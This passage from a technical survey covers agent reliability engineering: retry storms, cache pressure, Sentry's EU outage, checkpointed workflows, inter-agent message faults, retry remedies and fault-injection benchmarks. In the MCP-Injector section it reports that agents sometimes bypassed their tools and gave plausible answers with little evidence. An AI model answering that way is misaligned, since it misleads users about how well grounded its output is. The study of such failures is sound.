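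The most closely studied server recovered 8 to 9 minutes after the surge without retries. With retries, it delivered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. This is unsurprising because calls arriving at 60% of capacity add up to 2.4 times capacity when each is attempted four times.

Zhang and Wang found that having the server drop a call as soon as its client leaves helped but never restored service. Across all the runs, clients got answers to only 12% to 38% of the calls they made after the surge. A retry typically waited in the queue until less than half a second before its two-minute deadline, when the server started processing its prompt. In the traces, 79% to 85% of the server's prompt processing went to calls it later dropped.

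Request coalescing worked much better. A program in front of the server connected each retry to the original call if that call was still queued or running, so the retry added no work. Clients then received an answer to every call from the surge onward, although some came late. But when the server also dropped abandoned calls immediately, retries arrived too late to connect to the original calls, and service no longer recovered. Waiting ten seconds before dropping a call solved this. The prompts were artificial and the two-minute limit is far below the ten-minute default in the main SDKs, so a real service would fail under different conditions.

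### Slow agents that crowd out others

Agents can also keep a model server overloaded without retries. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replayed coding-agent sessions in which the median prompt had 25,600 tokens and about 98% of prompt tokens repeated the previous call. Servers cache the processed form of the repeated text, which can cut the work of reading a prompt by a factor of up to 50.

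A surge brings in more sessions than the cache can hold. The server discards some of the saved text and has to process it again when the agent's next call arrives. Calls slow down and sessions take longer to finish, so the cache becomes even more crowded as new sessions keep arriving.

Lu and colleagues doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes on a server that had been running well within its limits. Over the next hour, its rate of useful work fell to 17 sessions an hour, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. The median wait for the first token rose from about 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds. The slowdown from a 33% surge cleared up within twenty minutes. In a separate experiment with a burst of short sessions, the researchers ended all the sessions when the burst stopped, and service recovered within two minutes. When they let those sessions finish, the server kept getting worse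 even after the last one had ended.

In the researchers' simulations, slower tools made the cache more likely to be the first resource to run out, because an agent still needs its saved text after waiting for a tool. A slow database could therefore slow down model calls for agents that never use it.

### Sentry's outage of February 2026

Sentry sells software that tracks errors in other companies' programs. *Seer fixes Seer*, by Dubey, describes how Sentry's AI summaries of those errors failed in its EU region on 21 February 2026. The summaries used a Gemini model on Google's cloud. Sentry had paid for reserved capacity in one European region and used only about 12% of it. In several others it had best-effort capacity, with no guarantee.

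1. Google had a problem with the model, and the reserved region began to return 504 errors, which mean that a deadline had passed. Most calls there still succeeded.
2. Sentry's client software had a rule that temporarily blocklisted any region with six failures in a short period. The reserved region kept reaching six.
3. All the traffic moved to the best-effort regions, which couldn't handle it. One returned 429 errors, meaning that it had no capacity left, and the client blocklisted it. The next region followed, and so on.
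4. Within minutes the client had blocklisted every EU region, and each new call failed with an error saying that there was no region left to use.

About 80% to 90% of summary requests failed, and Sentry recorded about 42,000 errors. Six lines of code that exempted the reserved region from the blocklist ended the outage. Engineers had already made that exception in the US but forgot it when they bought reserved capacity in the EU.

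The rule made sense because a failed call took 2 to 4 seconds, and an interactive session with Sentry's debugging agent makes 50 to 100 model calls. But a fixed number of failures is a poor sign of an outage in a busy service. If a region handles 600 calls in the period, a 1% failure rate is enough to blocklist it. Sentry planned to switch to a rule based on the error rate.

### Restarting a run or resuming it

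Retries can also repeat work inside a single run. Abnormal, an email security company, has an agent that investigates suspicious messages. At first, Kafka, a queueing system, delivered each investigation to the agent as a single job. If the agent failed near the end, Kafka redelivered the job and the agent started over. This was acceptable when an investigation took a few quick calls but became wasteful as investigations grew longer.

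The waste can be calculated. If each of a run's *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*, and any failure restarts the run, the expected number of steps before the run finishes is

(1 − *s*ⁿ) / [(1 − *s*) × *s*ⁿ].

If the agent repeats only the failed step, the expected number is *n* / *s*.

| Failure rate per step | Steps for a 50-step run that restarts | Steps if only the failed step repeats |
|---|---|---|
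| 1% | 65 | 51 |
| 5% | 240 | 53 |

Abnormal moved to Temporal, a system that records each step as it finishes. Temporal separates the workflow, which determines what happens next, from activities, which do outside work such as model requests and tool calls. After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow code from the start but uses the saved result of each activity that already finished, so the first real call is the one that hadn't finished. The workflow has to take the same path each time it gets the same history, so model requests must be activities. Otherwise, the agent might take a different path during recovery.

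Each activity is now retried separately, and each kind of activity can have its own retry rule. For example, a rate-limited API may need a longer pause before a retry. If a service that provides essential evidence fails, the agent may have to withhold its verdict, but it can continue without a less important service.

Saved results can go out of date during a long outage, and actions that change external data may still need an idempotency key. Checkpoints also don't reduce the load from an activity that retries too often.

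### Late messages between agents

When several agents cooperate, one agent's slow tool becomes the next agent's late message. *When Messages Go Wrong* tested this kind of fault on 100 tasks, including web navigation, programming and office work, with three models and three arrangements of agents:

| Arrangement | How the worker's findings reach the final decision |
|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a verifier |
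| Flat | Through a verifier, and also by a direct second path |
| Hierarchical | Through a supervisor, which checks them and decides |

The injected faults affected only messages between parts of the workflow, not calls to the model. They included lost messages, messages that missed their deadline, old messages sent again, and messages with missing or altered content. In the main experiment, the fault occurred in 15,882 of 16,200 planned runs.

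A separate set of runs tracked how network problems affected the receiving agent. A fixed network delay caused a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. When a sender retried, the receiver consistently got the request twice, but duplicated network packets did not cause this.

In the main experiment, tasks failed in 73.4% of runs with a message timeout, the lowest rate for any kind of fault. Runs with missing message content had the highest rate, at 85.5%. Some of those tasks would have failed even without a fault. Among tasks that succeeded without one, the sequential and hierarchical arrangements failed about 97% of the time once a fault was added, compared with 37% to 62% for the flat arrangement, depending on the model. Switching to the flat arrangement turned 19% to 27% of failed runs into successes, while switching to another model did so for less than 5%.

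The flat arrangement did better because its second path still carried the worker's findings when the first one failed. The second path made almost no difference when the fault came before the worker had findings to send, and no run succeeded when the researchers disturbed every path. A run could also recover if the agent had another chance to get the information. In one group of website administration tasks, 110 runs lost a tool result partway through. The agent later obtained another table of data in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which it did not obtain another table failed.

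The right protection against lost messages was to resend them and discard duplicates, which raised success from 0% to 100% in a smaller test. The main experiment included messages that missed their deadline but none that arrived late and were still usable, so it can't show how much harm lateness alone does.

### Remedies and how they can fail

**Backoff** makes a client wait longer before each retry, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, usually up to a maximum. If a thousand agents fail at once and all follow this schedule, they also retry at the same times. Jitter, a random change to each wait, spreads the retries out. During a long outage, though, every client eventually reaches the maximum wait and keeps retrying at a steady rate, so Amazon also limits the number of retries. An agent's waits count against the time limit for its run, and five waits that start at one second and double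 each time add up to 31 seconds.

**Retry budgets** limit retries across many requests. Google suggests at most 60 retries a minute for each process, and Jones's *Naive Retries Considered Harmful* recommends retrying no more than 10% of requests in any five minutes. Amazon's SDK has used a token bucket since 2016. Retries use up tokens, and once none are left, the client can retry only at a fixed rate. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists a retry quota in the default mode of its current SDKs. With a 10% budget at each of three layers, a full outage produces at most 1.1³ = 1.33 times the normal number of requests instead of 27 times.

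In Zhang and Wang's tests, a retry budget restored service, but many calls from the surge never got an answer. A chat user can ask again, but an agent may be unable to finish its task if one call goes unanswered. A budget set as a percentage of calls also works badly for a process that makes only five, because 10% of five is less than one retry. Sharing a budget among many agents, for example in a gateway, avoids this.

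**Circuit breakers** stop calls to a service once failures pass a threshold. The caller gets an immediate error, and after a while the breaker lets a few calls through to test whether the service has recovered. An immediate error helps an agent because the model can choose another tool instead of waiting. Sentry's blocklist was a simple circuit breaker, and its outage shows that a breaker can cut off a service that mostly works. Amazon prefers token buckets because a system with a breaker has two modes of operation, which are hard to test, and can take much longer to recover.

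**Hedged requests** reduce the delay from an occasional slow call. If no answer has come by the time 95% of calls normally finish, the client sends a second copy and uses whichever answer arrives first. This normally adds about 5% more requests. If the whole service slows down, nearly every call passes the threshold and the load almost doubles, which is why Jones combines hedging with the 10% cap. The client should also cancel the slower copy, although some of the work may already be done. Hedging suits lookups, but sending a second copy of a refund request could pay the customer twice.

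**Fallback models** take over when the first model doesn't answer. The replacement needs enough spare capacity for the extra traffic, which Sentry's best-effort regions lacked. It also has to process the whole conversation from the beginning because it can't use the first provider's cache, so switching in the middle of a long run adds a lot of computation. The gateway that chooses between providers can also fail. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in such systems, includes rate-limit counters that leak and never recover. A gateway with that fault could keep avoiding a working provider. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), based on incidents in production, recommends regular health checks to guide routing.

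Services can also avoid useless work if each caller passes on how much time is left. In Google's example, a server sets a limit of 30 seconds, works for 7, and gives the next server a limit of 23. That server works for 4 seconds and passes on 19. Without these limits, the last server might spend 20 seconds on an answer that nobody can use. A strict limit can be wasteful for long jobs that save their progress, so Google suggests checking the deadline only after such a job saves a checkpoint.

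### Deliberate slowdowns

An attacker can cause the same problems on purpose. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable, usually by flooding it with requests. A few requests that never finish can also work, because each one takes up a slot that other requests need.

In Google's example, a system has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second, and each normally takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests hang until a 100-second deadline, those requests would need 5,000 threads, and 80.4% of all requests would fail. With a 10-second deadline, the hanging requests would need 500 threads, and the rest would go through normally.

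The example describes an accident, but an attacker who controls a website or tool that many agents use could make it hang in the same way. Suppose a harness can run 100 agents at once, a normal run takes one minute, and the harness stops any run after 30 minutes. If 5% of runs hang until that limit, the average run takes 2.45 minutes, and the harness gets through about 41 runs a minute instead of 100.

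The overload experiments give some idea of how long the damage could last. Lu and colleagues crippled a server for at least an hour with ten minutes of extra traffic, and Zhang and Wang kept one from recovering for at least twelve minutes with less than two. Both used ordinary requests, so an attacker might not need to find a security flaw. But both experiments ran on only one or two GPUs, and neither tested the per-customer limits that commercial providers normally impose.

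Those limits are one of the main defences. Google suggests that no client occupy more than 25% of the threads. A harness can similarly limit each outside tool, with a short time limit and a maximum wait that progress messages can't extend. The harness also needs a spending cap, because a tool that fails slowly enough to keep an agent retrying can run up a large bill for model calls without taking anything offline.

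## What fault injection benchmarks have measured

Fault injection benchmarks usually mix several kinds of fault, such as errors, wrong values and timeouts, and report one score for all of them. That score is of little use to an engineer worried about a slow database unless they also know how many of the faults were delays and whether the agent spent any time waiting.

### MCP-Injector and faults from bug reports

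Iannillo, who built ChaosLLM, is also the first author of *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Its injector, MCP-Injector, draws its faults from real bug reports. In September 2025, the researchers collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. After filtering, 57,240 threads remained, and GPT-4o sorted them by type of failure and by how long it lasted. About three quarters described no failure at all. The researchers based their fault profile on the 13,824 failures that GPT-4o could classify fully:

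| Fault | Share of the profile |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% |
| Wrong, slightly wrong or malformed result | 19.1% |
| Hang | 8.2% |
| Delay | 1.5% |

Timing faults make up only 9.7% of the profile, and most of those are hangs. Bug reports probably undercount delays, because few people report a call that was slow once. They also favour lasting problems, and 91.3% of the faults in the profile are permanent. The researchers treat the profile as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail.

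The agents waited in real time in these tests. A delay lasted 30 seconds, and a hang lasted until a time limit ended the call or the run. The researchers set the delay by hand at half the 60-second limit on MCP connections, so that a delayed result would still arrive.

Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, each ran in three harnesses. Each pairing of model and harness attempted each of 25 tasks three times without a proxy, three times with a proxy that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs in total. A language model graded the answers out of 10, and unfinished runs scored zero.

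The average task score fell from 8.08 with the proxy inactive to 3.23 with faults. Unfinished runs explain little of this drop, because the score still fell from 8.26 to 3.53 among runs that finished in both conditions.

Slow tools can't explain much of the fall to 3.23 either. Most faulted runs had one permanent fault, which began at the first tool call and lasted until the end. With the profile's weights, about 5 of the 450 faulted runs would have had every call delayed, and about 31 would have had every call hang. The fall therefore mostly reflects tools that returned errors or wrong results throughout, though the paper gives no separate scores for the delayed and hanging runs. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults were transient or intermittent.

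The damage depended heavily on the task. Scores fell by 19% on a unit conversion task but by 97% on one that needed live data about video games. Models can convert units from memory, and some did. In 27 of the 450 faulted runs (6%), the agent bypassed its tools, giving a plausible answer with little or no evidence from them. But 21 of the 450 runs with the inactive proxy met the same definition, so this was mostly ordinary behaviour rather than a response to faults. Bypassing tools can make an agent look resilient. In 17 of the 27 runs, the agent made no tool calls, so no fault could occur.

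### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* combines three tests of reliability in one function, R(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), called the reliability surface:

- *k* is the number of times the agent attempts the same task. All *k* runs have to succeed.
- *ε* is the amount of rewording in the task. At 0.1, for example, synonyms replace some words, and at 0.2 the user also adds irrelevant details or corrections.
- *λ* is the intensity of the faults. At 0.2, between 15% and 20% of tool calls go wrong.

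R is the probability that all *k* runs succeed under those conditions, averaged over the tasks. If each run independently has a 95% chance of success, R is 95% for one run, 90% for two and 66% for eight. An agent that seems dependable in a single test can therefore look much worse when it has to succeed every time.

None of the three variables measures the length of a delay. Two agents could face the same *λ* even if each fault delayed one by two seconds and the other by ten minutes.

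The benchmark's author, Gupta, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both old by now, on simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. A program checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking. Gupta also tested individual faults at *λ* = 0.2, with 80 runs for each:

| Faults | Successful runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 1 |
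| Partial results only | 97.5% | 2 |
| A mixture | 96.25% | 3 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 5 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and that agents handle timeouts well, but rate limits caused only four more failed runs than timeouts. If both faults were equally harmful, their six failures would still split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

The agents also didn't wait, because the injector returned a timeout message immediately without running the tool. This made a retry quick and safe. Gupta defined a "HighLatency" fault, but only in a lighter profile that the experiments didn't use.

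The overall effect of faults is hard to determine from the paper because it reports the same drops twice, 7.5 points for one agent design and 10 for the other, first as the effect of rewording and then as the effect of faults. One of these labels is probably a mistake.

### Fifteen models with few visible faults

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They selected each call for a fault with a probability of 20%, and drew the fault from seven types:

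| Fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Rate limit | 20% |
| Network error | 15% |
| Partial result | 5% |
| Malformed result | 3% |
| Empty result | 2% |

They define fault robustness as

min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1),

so a score of 1 means that faults did no measurable harm. Most models scored close to 1, while rewording the tasks caused clear losses for several of them. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully.

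That conclusion needs a qualification, because few of the faults reached the agent. According to the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then makes up to three attempts to recover from it, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees the fault only if all three attempts fail. The share of calls with a visible fault is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%,

and the share with a visible timeout is about 0.6%. In a run with 20 calls, the agent has about a 35% chance of seeing any fault and a 12% chance of seeing a timeout.

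This makes high scores easier to get than the 20% fault rate suggests. Even an agent that failed every run with a visible fault would keep about 65% of its normal accuracy on 20-call tasks and 90% on 5-call tasks. Scores near 1 are still good evidence of recovery on long tasks but little evidence of it on short ones.

The timeouts involved almost no waiting. The program paused for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds between attempts, so a fault added at most 0.6 seconds, far too little to trigger a real time limit or use up much of the 5 minutes allowed for each τ-bench task.

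### AgentChaos and faults in the model's replies

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* is the project page of a tool that interferes with the model API's replies, not with the results of tool calls. Woo and colleagues cite an accompanying paper by Tan, Sun and colleagues, accepted for the software engineering conference ASE 2026. (AgentChaosBench, the benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, is a separate project.)

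AgentChaos has six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a truncated reply, garbled text and a reply in the wrong format. Each can strike once, on every call, on a random 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. With combinations and other variants, this makes 65 configurations. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

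| Agent system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a fixed pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (agents that debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (agents in conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (an evolutionary design) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

Mini-SE, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points, but that was on SWE-bench Pro, so the figure isn't comparable.

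Truncated replies did more damage than crashes or timeouts. A program can detect a crash or timeout and retry, but it may treat a reply cut to 30% of its length as complete. Truncation was also hard to diagnose afterwards, with only 4.3% accuracy.

Client libraries are probably part of the reason crashes and timeouts have a milder effect. AgentChaos injects faults in the network layer, below the point where the main model SDKs retry requests, so a library can recover from a single error before it reaches the agent's own code.

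AgentChaos does not specify how long its timeout fault makes an agent wait. Its "Slow Response" fault, which delays a reply without changing it, would be the closest match to a latency spike, but the project page gives no result for it.

*AgentNoiseBench* adds confusing user requests and incomplete or wrong tool information to existing benchmarks while keeping the tasks solvable. It found that current agents are sensitive to both. It is further from latency testing because its tool noise does not include delays.

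Here is what the four benchmarks with timing faults offer someone interested in latency:

| Benchmark | Timing faults | Wait per fault | Separate result for timing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Injector | 9.7% of the profile | 30 seconds, or until a limit expires | None |
| ReliabilityBench | A quarter of the faults in its mixed profile | None | 79 of 80 runs succeeded |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 30% of faults | At most 0.6 seconds | None |
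| AgentChaos | One of six basic types, plus a slow response | Not stated | Less harm than truncation |

### Harness design and model size

The MCP-Injector paper concludes that a harness's error handling appears to matter more than model size. AgentChaos makes the stronger claim that architecture, not model capability, determines robustness. The evidence supports weaker versions of both claims.

In tests with MCP-Injector, faults lowered the scores of agents in LangChain the least. Scores out of 10 fell by a further 0.93 points for agents in MCP-Bench's own harness, which plans several tool calls at a time, and by a further 0.84 points for agents in OpenAI's Agents SDK. Only the 0.93-point difference was statistically significant, and only barely (*p* = 0.048, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The MCP-Bench harness also made many more tool calls, so its runs averaged 8.6 faults each,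 compared with 2.3 for LangChain. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* therefore calls the harness effect suggestive.

The harnesses did behave differently after a failure. MCP-Bench's planner called a different tool 68% of the time, whereas agents in the other two harnesses most often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. This fits their designs, since the planner makes a new list of tool calls each round, while the other two harnesses end the run as soon as the model replies without a tool call.

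The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better. The largest harness effect was 0.93 points, about 12% of the fault-free score. A model-size effect three times as large could have gone undetected, so the experiment can't establish whether model size or the harness matters more.

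AgentChaos tests more models and agent designs, but its claim depends mainly on MapCoder, which lost far more than the other designs with every model. Without MapCoder, the designs' losses differ by 1 to 6 points for any one model, and the models' losses differ by 5 to 6 points for any one design. The ranking of designs also varies by model, although the project page describes it as identical across all four. In the page's own figures, EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models.

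*When Messages Go Wrong* has the strongest evidence that design matters more than the model, since adding a second path for the worker's findings rescued far more failed runs than changing the model did. But five of the six faults in its main experiment hit the handoff that the second path bypassed. The result clearly shows that redundancy helps when it covers the part that fails, which is narrower than showing that design matters more in general.

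ReliabilityBench found little difference between its two models. Its simpler agent design, ReAct, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, so their results can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the task.

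Model size is also a poor predictor of how models handle faults. In Woo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B responded to transient errors in opposite ways, although both have about 8 billion parameters. ToolMaze found that larger models improved much less in recovery than in ordinary success. Developers therefore can't count on a bigger model to fix poor fault handling, but the choice of model can still matter a great deal.

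### Wrong results and late results

A plausible wrong result seems to do more harm than a late one, at least when the tool only reads data. In ChaosLLM, slow tools did no harm, but slightly wrong results misled the agents in about half of the runs. Mazumder and Lia also found that agents coped better with timeouts than with stale or incomplete data, as did Kaynar and colleagues, but both teams used timeout errors instead of real delays.

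The reason is probably that a timeout is visible, so an agent can correct the problem or retry. *When Messages Go Wrong* measured how often a failed run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. This happened in 76.2% of failures after an incomplete message, 26.3% after an altered one, and none after a missed deadline.

The failure rates for incomplete messages and timeouts were closer, and the scoring may explain part of the difference. In one run, the agents gave the right answer, but the run still counted as a failure because a message lacked the required evidence. The harm from wrong information also depended heavily on the type of task. In the flat arrangement, which has the second path, altered information caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of coding runs. Incomplete information caused failure in 53% of shopping runs and all coding runs.

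Hangs are an exception. In ChaosLLM, agents got even fewer runs right when a tool hung than when it returned slightly wrong results. A hang is at least obvious, because the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

The comparison could also give a different result for tools that change something. Li's experiments showed that a late reply can lead an agent to issue a refund twice, but none of the four benchmarks can detect this. The timeouts in ReliabilityBench and in Rabanser and colleagues' study replace the call, so the action never takes place. MCP-Injector's hang also holds back the request, and AgentChaos interferes only with calls to the model.

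### Unplanned delays in ordinary benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks inject no faults, but the agents they test still depend on servers that are sometimes slow. Most of these benchmarks also limit the length of each run and count any run that exceeds the limit as a failure, whatever the cause.

Suppose an agent would solve a share *p* of the tasks on perfect infrastructure, and infrastructure problems ruin a share *f* of its runs at random. Its measured score is then

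*p*(1 − *f*).

With *p* = 80% and *f* = 5%, the score is 76%. Two equally good models could therefore score four points apart if faults occurred only while one of them was being tested.

Slow replies alone can use up a run's time limit, even if the agent makes no mistakes. At the median wait of 2.7 seconds that Sreenivasa measured, a customer service run with 20 model replies spends 54 seconds waiting. If each reply took 15 seconds, the same run would reach the 5-minute limit that Rabanser and colleagues set for τ-bench.

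In the MCP-Injector experiments, the researchers initially allowed 1,500 seconds per run, and the slowest fault-free run they kept from this period took 1,449 seconds. A 4% slowdown would have made it fail. They later doubled the limit and repeated runs that had failed because of timeouts or setup mistakes. By the published counts, 4 of the 25 fault-free runs they repeated then finished. That is less than 0.5% of all 900 fault-free runs, so the original limit had little effect here, but the effect could have been much larger with a slower server.

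A time limit can also make a comparison between models depend on the hardware. Both gpt-oss models ran on the same desktop computer, a Mac Studio. With faults, the larger model left 20 runs unfinished, 18 of them because time ran out, and the smaller model left 10 unfinished. Some of those 18 runs might have finished on a faster machine, so the gap between the models may partly reflect the computer's speed rather than how well each model copes with faults.

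Other resource limits work in a similar way. Both models had a context limit of 16,000 tokens, and the larger one wrote more, so it was likely to reach the limit sooner. In coding benchmarks, a test suite that runs normally on a large machine may run out of memory or time on a small one. If the benchmark records only a pass or a fail, running out of memory or time looks the same as a failure caused by bad code.

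Server load can also change what a model writes. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, but agents still often solved a task in some of five runs and failed it in others. They mention the way a busy server groups requests as one possible cause. The size of the group can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the agent may then take different steps in the task.

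To limit these effects, a tester can alternate between the models being compared, so that a slow hour affects them equally, and record response times and the cause of each failure. The rules for repeating runs also need to be the same for every model. Repeating only the failures raises the score, because runs that succeeded by luck are not tested again.
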